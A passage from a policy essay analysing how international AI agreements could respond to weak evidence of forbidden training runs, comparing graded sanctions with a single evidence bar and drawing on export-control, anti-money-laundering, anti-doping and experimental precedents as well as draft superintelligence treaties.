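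*Losing chips or cloud access* can deter by spoiling the project, even if it does no other damage. A violator that loses its gain whenever the score falls between 0.75 and 2.5 keeps only 39% of that gain on average. But the evidence has to arrive before the run finishes, and a ban on new chips doesn't affect those already installed. A cloud provider can act faster, if it isn't in the violator's country.

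Courts already accept weaker proof for urgent, temporary measures. According to *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019), judges often grant preliminary injunctions on a standard of proof below 50%, and sometimes on only the applicant's sworn statement. They require stronger proof as the case approaches a final judgment.

*Shifting the burden of proof* means that a state must show that it complied once there is suspicious evidence against it. The figures in the table assume that nine in ten compliant states can do this and that three in ten violators can fake the proof. The severity needed hardly changes from 0.37, but only about 2% of compliant states are penalized instead of 22%. Guerra and colleagues describe a milder version in German and Swiss law, where judges normally must be fully convinced but accept weaker evidence for facts that are notoriously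 hard to prove, such as the theft of an insured item. A state that cannot show what a building does without revealing military secrets would gain little from the chance to clear itself.

*Accumulating strikes* turns weak findings into strong evidence. A violator has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.75 three times in a row, while a compliant state has a 1.2% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 40, which is stronger evidence than a single score of 2.5. This calculation assumes that the findings are independent, but a lawful data centre whose design looks suspicious will look suspicious every year. The violation must also last long enough for the strikes to accumulate, and a forbidden training run might be over within months.

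Three existing systems use some of these measures.

### The Unverified List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects some US exports after they arrive, to confirm that the declared buyer still has them and is using them as promised. BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to carry out these end-use checks in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts a foreign company on its Unverified List when it cannot complete a check to confirm that the company is a legitimate buyer. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that the agency may not yet have enough information to put the company on the harsher Entity List. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for an unverified company, must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no licence, and must file an electronic record of every physical shipment.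 The burden of proof shifts to the company, which must demonstrate its legitimacy to get off the list.

Exporters need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List with the items its entry specifies, which can amount to cutting the company off from American technology. Yet listing a company requires modest evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company acts against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

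On 7 October 2022 BIS connected the two lists. If a foreign government did not enable a check within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List and, after another 60 days, move it to the Entity List. A company could now be listed because its government kept refusing to cooperate, even if the company had done nothing wrong. On the same day BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies.

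Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that China had not allowed a check for more than two years before the change (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). BIS completed over 130 checks in the following year. It removed 25 of 28 entities from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022 (Shepardson, 2023), and another 27 Chinese entities in August 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Removes Chinese Companies, Others From Unverified List*, 2023).

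Axelrod credited the policy directly, but China also ended its pandemic lockdowns in December 2022, two months after the policy changed. The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that Axelrod dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns. The October rule also removed nine Chinese organisations because BIS had been able to verify them, so there had been some cooperation before the change.

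Still, the policy probably mattered. In November 2022, while the lockdowns were in force, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that affected Chinese organisations were contacting American officials to ask for checks. The threat of being put on the Entity List gave them a reason to want inspections. The Unverified List alone had been too mild to make their government cooperate.

Russia, by contrast, refused checks. BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The United States had already imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little left to lose by refusing.

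The policy deterred non-cooperation, but completed checks don't show how many other goods went to forbidden users, or whether fewer did so than before. The checks also may not have been thorough. A former Commerce official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry had sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

The policy can work against a powerful state, as it did with China, but the conditions there were fairly special. The penalty fell on companies that wanted American goods and could press their own government to let inspectors in. A secret government laboratory with its own stock of chips would have no such reason to press for inspections. The responder also has to keep using the next step up, which here is the Entity List. BIS added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*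 (2026) found that it made no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. A Chinese official deciding whether to delay a check in spring 2026 would have had less reason to worry about a listing.

### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates countries' laws and how well they work, and publicly names the countries with serious weaknesses. A country on its grey list has agreed to fix its weaknesses by set dates under closer monitoring. Countries that do not cooperate risk being put on the blacklist, and in the worst cases FATF also calls for financial countermeasures. After its October 2026 meeting, the blacklist consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

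Grey-listing imposes no formal sanction. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks need not apply enhanced checks to every customer connected to a listed country. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks and investors enforce the list by treating it as information about risk and restricting a listed country's access to capital.

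Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated how much capital a country loses when it is grey-listed. They used quarterly data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and compared a country's inflows in the window from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after with its inflows at other times. Interest rates, credit ratings and many other factors also move capital, so they used a statistical method called lasso to choose the controls from 2,842 candidates. Lasso selected the variables that best predicted inflows and those that best predicted grey-listing, and they then included both sets in an ordinary regression.

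Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0%, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6%. When Kida and Paetzold varied the number of quarters around the listing, their estimate of the total fall ranged from 4.8% to 8.2%. These figures measure lost investment and lending, so they don't mean that a country becomes 7.6% poorer.

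The true effect may be much smaller. Listings made up only about 0.7% of Kida and Paetzold's observations, and several earlier studies they review found little or no effect. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found that only 40% to 70% of the lost flows return when a country leaves the list. This weakens the incentive to reform, because a country that does everything the FATF asks recovers only part of what it lost.

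Countries usually carry out the reforms. By the FATF's own count, reproduced in SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, it had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions by October 2024, and 85 of them had made the necessary changes and left the process. Some would have reformed anyway, and others may have passed laws that they barely enforce. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial flows and do not measure whether money laundering declined. The grey list deters weak safeguards, which is closer to deterring poor record-keeping at AI laboratories than to deterring a forbidden training run.

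A listing of this kind would be harder to use against a powerful state. The FATF needs a consensus of its members to list a country, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), so a large member and its allies can resist a listing. Members can still be listed, as Turkey and South Africa have been. The market penalty is also smaller for rich countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2% in advanced ones. Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size and other unusual characteristics, so their estimate can't be used to predict the effect of listing China.

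The FATF has tried to direct more attention to countries that matter to the financial system. The criteria in FATF (2024) give priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with financial assets above $10 billion, and usually spare the least developed countries. In October 2026 the FATF adopted an evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. If that evaluation found serious weaknesses, the effect of a listing would still depend on foreign banks treating the issuer of the dollar as a risk, and it is hard to imagine them doing so.

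### Missed drug tests

Anti-doping authorities have gone furthest in punishing missing evidence. Many drugs leave the body within days, so testers need to reach athletes without warning, and athletes can avoid failing a test by being impossible to find. The 2021 edition of the World Anti-Doping Code therefore requires top athletes to report where they will be and to name a 60-minute slot every day when testers can find them. Any combination of three missed tests and filing failures within 12 months is itself a violation. The usual ban is two years, which a tribunal can reduce to one if the athlete was less at fault. The ban for intentional doping is normally four years.

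The authorities do not have to show that the athlete took anything. The American sprinter Christian Coleman, the 2019 world champion over 100 metres, missed the Tokyo Olympics under this rule, although the tribunal that banned him stressed that nobody had suggested he had doped. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later shortened his ban from two years to 18 months.

The penalty is substantial, at half the usual ban for intentional doping. But because it applies only at the third missed test in 12 months, an athlete who expects to fail a test can miss two in that period without a ban. Deliberate evasion carries a ban of up to four years even the first time, but the authorities have to prove that it was deliberate. The rule mainly deters athletes from being repeatedly unavailable for testing. That should make doping riskier, but the rule's separate effect on doping is hard to measure because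 laboratories and other testing methods were improving over the same years.

Athletes have little choice but to accept these terms, since a ban shuts them out of nearly every major competition. Governments have more room to resist. After Russia's state-run doping programme was exposed, the World Anti-Doping Agency demanded data from Moscow's drug-testing laboratory. Russia handed over the data in January 2019, and investigators found that someone had deleted and altered parts of it. In December 2019 the agency punished the tampering by barring Russia from competing under its name and flag at major events for four years. It did not need to establish which athletes the missing records would have incriminated.

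A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the length of the penalty. Hundreds of Russian athletes competed at the Tokyo Olympics under the initials of their national Olympic committee and won 71 medals. The agency had found a form of obstruction it could prove even against a powerful state, but the reduced penalty left Russia with most of what it wanted from the Games.

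## How responses to weak evidence can harm honest parties and weaken the top sanction

In the illustrative running example, a low-rung penalty of 0.37 would deter an open violation, but a compliant state would also receive it 22% of the time. Together with the small risk of a wrongful top sanction, this gives a compliant state an expected penalty of about 0.09 each time the responder judges it. A company facing that penalty would drop any suspicious-looking lawful project worth less than 0.09.

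The responder could deter the same violator without a low rung by lowering the threshold for the top sanction from 2.5 to about 1.95. Compliant states would then receive the top sanction 2.6% of the time, for an expected penalty of about 0.026. The ladder deters no better, and its expected penalty for compliant states is more than three times as large.

### Why the lower bar is cheaper

Violators are 2.8 times as likely as compliant states to score between 0.75 and 2.5, the range where the low rung applies. Each 0.01 that the low rung adds to the expected penalty for complying therefore adds 0.028 to the expected penalty for violating, which increases the deterrence margin by 0.018. Lowering the bar for the top sanction from 2.5 to 1.95 increases the margin by 0.077 for each 0.01 added to the expected penalty for complying, because violators are 8.7 times as likely as compliant states to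 score between 1.95 and 2.5.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma also applies when sanctions differ in severity. For a given total of expected wrongful punishment, the responder deters most by using only its heaviest sanction, and only when the evidence is strongest. If the responder accepted the ladder's 0.09 of expected wrongful punishment but used only the top sanction, it could lower the bar to about 1.35, and the margin would be 0.47 instead of 0.30. Kaplow points out that many legal rules already have this form, with liability above a threshold of evidence and none below it.

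Both policies are designed for a violator that acts openly. One that could mask at no cost would get past either of them.

### How much worse a wrongful top sanction must be

So far, the comparison has treated the harm of a wrongful penalty as proportional to its size. Among 100 compliant states, the ladder wrongly puts 22 on the low rung and gives the top sanction to fewer than one, while the lower bar gives the top sanction to between two and three. The ladder therefore spares about two states a wrongful top sanction but gives 22 others a wrongful low-rung penalty. That is an improvement only if a wrongful top sanction does more than about eleven times as much harm as a wrongful low-rung penalty.

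The top sanction is only 2.7 times as severe as the low rung, so for it to do eleven times as much harm, the harm would have to grow more than fivefold each time the sanction's severity doubled. That is hard to believe if both sanctions are cuts in chip imports that differ only in length.

It is much easier to believe if the top sanction is military action. Suppose an agreement has ten compliant members and the responder judges each of them once a year. Under the ladder, the responder would wrongly impose the low rung about twice a year and the top sanction about once every 16 years. Under the lower bar, it would wrongly impose the top sanction about once every four years. If that sanction were an air strike on a data centre, each mistake could kill people and start a war, and a few undeserved suspensions from joint research would be trivial by comparison. But even one mistaken strike in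 16 years seems far too many, which suggests a bar well above 2.5 for the use of force.

If the top sanction is a military strike, the low rung is also harder to design, because it has to hurt a violator more than a third as much as the strike would. Suspending joint research would do far less harm than that. The ladder therefore works best when the top sanction harms the world much more than it harms its target. For example, a strike might destroy only one of the target's buildings but risk a war between nuclear powers, and a long loss of chips could well hurt the target a third as much as losing the building.

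Starting the low rung at stronger evidence also makes the ladder more attractive:

| Score at which the low rung starts | Severity needed to deter | Compliant states on the low rung | Expected penalty for a compliant state | How many times worse a wrongful top sanction must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.41 | 34.8% | 0.147 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 22.0% | 0.089 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 15.2% | 0.065 | 8 |
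| 1.5 | 0.53 | 6.1% | 0.038 | 3 |

Moving the start of the low rung from 0.75 to 1.0 hardly changes the severity needed to deter, but it spares nearly a third of the compliant states that would otherwise be penalized on that rung. A drafter who looked only for the mildest low rung that deters would choose 0.75, which is a poor choice once wrongful penalties are taken into account.

Legal scholars and economists have made the general case for grading penalties. In *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence*, Lando (2005) argues for it because sanctions are costly to impose and because convicting an innocent person is more unfair when the sanction is larger. In the running example, these reasons favour the ladder over the lower bar only if the cost or unfairness grows much faster than the sanction.

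*Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2016) proposes an intermediate verdict that improves welfare without increasing wrongful convictions or the incentive to offend. It separates convicted defendants by how much doubt remains, whereas a small sanction for weak evidence falls on parties that would otherwise have gone free. A similar rule in the running example might impose a sanction of 0.7 for scores between 1.95 and 2.5 and 1.3 for higher scores. This would still deter the violator and would lower a compliant state's expected penalty from 0.026 to 0.022. But the responder would need a top sanction larger than 1, which it may not have.

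The best argument for the ladder may be political. A responder that starts at even odds of a violation is only 86% confident at a score of 1.95. If its members will not cut off a major power's chips at that confidence, formally lowering the bar achieves nothing, and they must choose between a ladder and a high bar alone.

### Undoing a wrongful penalty

The responder can reduce the burden on honest states by choosing low-rung measures that it can lift and by compensating states that turn out to be innocent. Suppose that states can clear themselves afterwards as often as in the earlier example of a shifted burden of proof, and that they recover all their losses when they do. A low rung of 0.36 would again be enough to deter, and the expected penalty for a compliant state would fall to about 0.014, lower than under the single bar.

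This advantage depends on the top sanction being harder to undo. If the responder could reverse wrongful top sanctions just as reliably, the figures would be about 0.011 for the ladder and 0.005 for a single bar, and the responder would have to lower that bar to 1.66. Compensation is therefore a good argument for a ladder when the top sanction is irreversible, but a weak one when the top sanction is a chip cut-off.

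A response to weak evidence also has to restore what an innocent party lost. Countries that leave the money-laundering grey list recover only part of the capital they lost. A laboratory that lost four months of computing power could get its money back, but not its position relative to competitors that kept working. If the responder compensated every state it failed to prove guilty, it would also compensate successful violators, and the low rung would stop deterring them.

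### When the responder settles for the milder response

A ladder can also weaken deterrence by tempting the responder to use a low rung when it would otherwise have imposed the top sanction. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a responder that decides after seeing the evidence chooses the response with the highest value of

benefit of punishing a guilty party − (probability that the party is innocent × cost of a mistake)

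An invented example shows how this goes wrong. A strong response has a benefit of 0.5, a mistake with it costs 1, and it does damage of 1 to its target. A weak response has a benefit of 0.3, a mistake costs 0.4, and the damage is 0.3. The values to the responder at three levels of confidence are:

| Confidence in guilt | Value of the strong response | Value of the weak response | What the responder does |
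|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.10 | 0.06 | Uses the weak response instead of doing nothing |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.12 | Uses the weak response instead of the strong one |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 | Uses the strong response, as before |

The weak response adds a penalty when the responder is between 25% and 50% confident. Between 50% and 67%, it replaces a harsher penalty and reduces the damage to the target from 1 to 0.3.

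Whether this weakens deterrence overall depends on how often violators produce each kind of evidence. In the running example, if the responder's prior stays fixed at 50%, adding the weak response reduces the deterrence margin from 0.547 to 0.482. About half of the loss comes from replacing the strong response. The other half comes from punishing on evidence that leaves the responder less than 50% confident of a violation. With an even prior, such evidence points towards innocence, so punishing on it hits compliant states more often than violators.

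With a prior of 10%, the margin falls only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.213, and with a prior of 5% it rises from 0.109 to 0.120. A responder that trusts the suspect would seldom have used the strong response anyway, so it gains more from having a weak one. The temptation to use the weak response instead of the strong one is therefore most harmful among rivals that already suspect each other and are willing to act.

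Baliga and colleagues also prove that adding a response at least as destructive as the existing one never weakens deterrence. After any given evidence, the responder either acts as it would have before or does something at least as damaging, and potential attackers take this into account. Baliga and colleagues see this as support for the spirit of the 2018 American nuclear review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. They add that their model leaves out some objections, such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

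In June 2013, the United States had high confidence that the red line had been crossed in Syria, and it decided to give the opposition more support. This looks somewhat like substituting a milder response for a strike, but Obama might have done nothing at all without that option.

### Promising not to compromise

Baliga and colleagues suggest that a responder can benefit from promising never to use the weaker response. An AI agreement could make a less sweeping promise. In the example above, it could allow the weak response below 50% confidence and require the strong one above it. The responder would be tempted to break this promise between 50% and 67% confidence, but its gain from doing so would fall from 0.1 to zero over that range. Governments might keep a promise when they would gain so little by breaking it, though the gain would be much larger if the strong response meant confronting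 a nuclear power.

Courts face the same temptation. Some American states let jurors choose the sentence, and critics worry that jurors who doubt a defendant's guilt will convict but impose a light sentence. Lundberg argues in *Sentencing discretion and burdens of proof* that anyone who chooses the sentence to maximise expected utility will compromise in this way. Having different people decide the verdict and the sentence can reduce the problem. In an AI agreement, a technical panel could report how strong the evidence was, and a schedule fixed in advance could determine the sanction.

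The panel might then adjust its findings to avoid a sanction it thought too harsh. Huey (2024), in a Caltech thesis, models this reaction in criminal trials. Someone who cannot choose a lighter sentence may acquit a defendant they would otherwise have convicted. But having different people decide the verdict and the sentence can also produce more convictions, because the person who convicts leaves the burden of departing from the lawful sentence to someone else. A fixed schedule is therefore likely to work better if panel members are accountable for the accuracy of their findings and someone else is accountable for the sanction.

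Plea bargains are another alternative to graded verdicts in criminal courts. Siegel and Strulovici find that a well-chosen plea offer combined with two verdicts is better than any system with several verdicts. In the running example with a bar of 1.95, a violator expects to lose about 0.33 if the responder judges its case, while a compliant state expects to lose 0.026. If the responder offered every suspect a settlement of 0.3, violators would accept and compliant states would refuse, so this mild penalty would fall only on violators.

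The responder would know that any state that refused was innocent, but it would still have to judge the case and sometimes impose the top sanction, since otherwise violators would refuse too. *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2020) cites commitment as one reason for combining plea bargains with all-or-nothing verdicts and extreme sentences. A court can bind itself to such a rule more easily than a group of governments can.

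### Late parents and the price of a breach

A mild penalty may also change how people think about breaking a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. A teacher had to stay behind when parents came after the 4 p.m. closing time. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. They withdrew it at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four never had a fine.

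| Average number of late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that introduced the fine, and it stayed high after they withdrew it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, found the same pattern at another ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness there was significantly higher after the fine ended than while it was in force. The families that were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most.

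Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The second is that parents learned from the fine that the centre was lenient. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they came late too often, so they might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. When the centre responded with a small fine, they concluded that nothing worse would follow. The lateness continued after the fine ended, and the second explanation accounts for this more simply, because parents could not unlearn what the fine had taught them.

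Governments probably feel less guilt about breaking a rule than parents do about keeping a teacher waiting, so the second explanation matters more for AI red lines. A state that crosses one doesn't know how its rivals will react. If they suspend it from joint research, it may conclude that they won't do anything harsher.

But the centres knew exactly who was late, so the fine was their whole response to a proven breach. A mild response to weak evidence reveals much less about the responder, especially if the agreement states in advance that stronger evidence will bring a harsher sanction. The daycare result is therefore mainly a reason not to impose a mild sanction when the evidence already justifies the top one, because a violator would learn from that how far it could go.

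Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, had much better results with penalties that could escalate. From January 2013, it penalised late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. It introduced all these features together, so the fall does not show how much the threat of exclusion contributed.

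Automatic escalation is harder to copy when the breach is uncertain. If an agreement imposed the top sanction after two suspicious findings in a row, each scoring above 0.75, about 5% of compliant states would receive it, even if the findings were independent. That is twice the rate under the lower single bar. An agreement can avoid some of these mistakes by escalating only when the suspect does something avoidable, such as refusing an inspection. The American rule on missed export checks works roughly this way, except that the government, not the company, may be the one that refuses.

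### Punishing people on unreliable reports

The most direct evidence against ladders comes from an experiment with 192 participants in Bonn, reported in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010). Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each unit in the pool paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained from contributions, but each player did better by keeping the money. In most groups, players then saw a report of what each of the others had contributed and could pay one unit to take three from another player.

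Grechenig and colleagues varied how often the reports were correct. An incorrect report showed a random number. One set of groups saw unreliable reports but could not punish.

| Reports that were correct | How often players punished | Average punishment points when they did | Average contribution | Share of the possible group gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 | 56% |
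| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 | 46% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 | 10% |
| 50%, no punishment allowed | – | – | 8.8 | 44% |

When half the reports were wrong, players punished about twice as often as they did with perfect information, but each punishment was a little milder. They had adopted something like a ladder on their own. Contributions were at most slightly higher than in the groups that could not punish, and the difference may have been due to chance. The cost of all the punishment left the groups much worse off. Players who had contributed at least the average amount tended to contribute less after being punished, so wrongful punishment also discouraged the people who were cooperating.

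Grechenig and colleagues conclude that intermediate sanctions are probably a mistake. In their view, the responder should impose the full sanction if the evidence is good enough and no sanction otherwise. Their least reliable reports are about as strong as the evidence behind the low rung in the running example. A report of a contribution below 10 was 2.9 times as likely for a player who gave nothing as for one who gave everything (a calculation not in their paper), and the corresponding ratio for the low rung is 2.8.

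The result was more encouraging when reports were 90% accurate. Contributions stayed almost as high as with perfect reports, although the groups gained no more overall than groups without punishment. At that accuracy, a reported contribution below 10 was about 19 times as likely for a player who gave nothing. A low rung that required evidence this strong would start at a score of about 2.7, which is above the bar for the top sanction.

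An organised agreement would probably work better than the experiment suggests, because the experiment let any player punish any other without a rule about evidence or a discussion of the case. In the study by Baumann and Friehe, a neutral third person decided whether to punish, and punishment depended strongly on the quality of the evidence. An agreement could similarly require a common body to make a finding before any member imposed even a mild sanction.

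In another experiment with a common pool, Sousa (2010) found that the ability to punish did not sustain cooperation when punishment was unlikely to take effect. This result favours more frequent penalties, but in the Bonn experiment the frequent penalties fell on many people who had cooperated.

Honest members' support for a common body may also depend on how it treats them. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players choose between groups with different ways of punishing. The popularity of central punishment depended on the combination of how well players could observe one another and whether cooperative players escaped punishment. Governments also choose whether to stay in an agreement, and a body that penalised one compliant member in five on weak evidence could find it hard to keep its members.

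## What draft AI agreements provide when evidence is inconclusive

No one has yet had to judge a case with inconclusive evidence under an international AI agreement. The best guide to how that might be done is a handful of drafts and technical reports published since 2025. They describe in detail how to detect a violation but offer much less guidance for members who suspect one and cannot prove it.

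### Two draft treaties against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored building. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much the same articles but a different council.

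Both drafts contain these responses:

| Response | Evidence required | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A concern, which may be about an ambiguous situation | Any member | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to answer |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The executive council | 24 hours to admit the inspectors |
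| Switching chips off | Verification cannot give enough assurance that their use is lawful | The verification agency | None stated |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, a call for sanctions | A finding that a member violated the agreement | The executive council | None stated |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Any member, with a council review afterwards | None stated |

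The drafts differ most over inspections. In the MIRI version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. In the annotated treaty, the council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and can approve an inspection by majority vote. Eight members could send inspectors into China or the United States against its wishes, which would presumably make both countries slower to join. In both drafts, the inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

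Neither draft sets a level of confidence for any of these steps. "Credible" could describe a single defector's story or a case that would convince a court.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also requires less evidence for bombing a data centre than for sanctions. The council must determine that someone broke the agreement before it can call for sanctions, but a single state needs only credible evidence that another is working on superintelligence, or is about to start, before bombing a data centre. The state may use force only as a last resort, and outside emergencies it must first try measures such as trade restrictions. It must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for the earlier steps in the hope that members will wait for a ruling, but they accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security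 requires.

Neither draft discusses what this means for a careful violator. If it keeps the evidence inconclusive, it has little to fear from the council, though another member could still attack it. If the violator has nuclear weapons, deterrence depends on whether any government would attack it on evidence it can dispute. Most governments probably wouldn't, and the violator would know that. Members could impose trade restrictions on their own in the meantime, but the drafts do not require them to or specify how severe the restrictions should be.

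### Rules that do not require proof of a forbidden run

The drafts are stronger where they create duties that a responder can check directly. A member must let inspectors in within 24 hours, must not hide activities from other members' satellites, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. A state that breaches any of these duties has broken the agreement, regardless of what the suspected site contains. The annotated treaty also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the responder does not have to prove intent.

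The council can act against a member that refuses an inspection, but neither draft specifies a penalty for refusing, let alone one close to the penalty for a proven violation. A guilty state would have to guess how the council would respond to a refusal, and it might reasonably guess that a divided council would do nothing.

Switching chips off is the most promising lower-level response in either text. If the verification agency cannot get enough assurance that a group of chips is doing only permitted work, the operator must turn them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Nobody has to decide that a violation occurred. Masking usually helps a violator, but under this rule a violator that makes its activity impossible to interpret loses the use of its chips. Such a loss would deter many violators, since it ends both the forbidden run and the lawful work around it.

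The rule would also seriously harm honest operators if the monitoring technology were poor, and members might then press the agency to accept weaker assurance. The rule covers only chips that inspectors know about, so a violator that expected it to work well would have more reason to build a secret site.

### What the verification reports leave open

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI. The three technical methods are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, so inconclusive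 findings would be common in the early years of an agreement.

Their report has a short appendix on what to do with such findings. It lists five options, each more severe than the one before. The last column here is an inference from earlier sections and is not in the report:

| Option | What it involves | Likely cost to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Experts from both sides discuss the anomaly | Almost none |
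| Focused investigation | More interviews, sampling and surveillance of the suspect site | Some effort and a real risk of exposure |
| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more than usual, and people may inspect the code | Lost secrets and a higher risk of exposure |
| Precautionary pause | The suspect turns off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation | High, but a hidden cluster can keep running |
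| Partial penalty | The responder imposes part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability | Whatever the members have agreed |

This partial penalty is closer to a ladder of responses than anything in the two treaties, because it lets members penalise a suspect without first deciding that it is guilty. But Baker and colleagues give it only one sentence. It is meant to stop a state from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones, but they do not suggest how large it should be, who should impose it or how strong the evidence must be. The size matters a great deal. In the illustrative example, a response to weak evidence had to be more than a third as severe as the top sanction to deter even a violator that did no masking.

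Imposing the whole penalty at random seems like a bad idea. A 40% chance of losing all chip imports carries the same average loss as a certain 40% cut, but an unlucky innocent state would lose all of them, and its government would have to explain to its public that the penalty had been decided by chance.

To protect secrets, a compliance test might output only "yes" or "no", but members also need to know how strong the evidence is to choose a response from the ladder. A "no" from a test that wrongly fails one honest run in ten deserves a milder response than a "no" from a test that wrongly fails one in a thousand. Members could measure each test's error rates before the agreement starts and decide then which response each result allows.

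Baker and colleagues also point out that a state can prevent a verifier from finding a violation by refusing to cooperate. They suggest presuming, as nuclear inspectors do, that such a state has something to hide, or making the refusal itself a violation. The second approach works like the obstruction penalty in the running example and is safer for honest states with military secrets.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, including MIRI's draft and the report by Baker and colleagues. Six of the eight provide for challenge inspections, and four include kill switches for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not specify what response should follow detection, or what would make that response deter violations. Much of the field has the same gap. By their count, one of the eight, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms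 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), lists up to a hundred separate policies, but even perfect detection would not settle how governments should respond to an alarm.

Evidence is most likely to be weak when a data centre is small or deliberately hidden. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. At a tenth of that size, its cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A 100-chip data centre fits in a 12-metre container. If someone is actively hiding the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed. The draft treaties restrict clusters of more than 16 chips, so the evidence may never get beyond suspicion for forbidden sites across a huge range of sizes.

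### Three inspections or seven

Better technology would narrow this range, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, illustrates this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would reassure the United States but give it an opportunity to spy.

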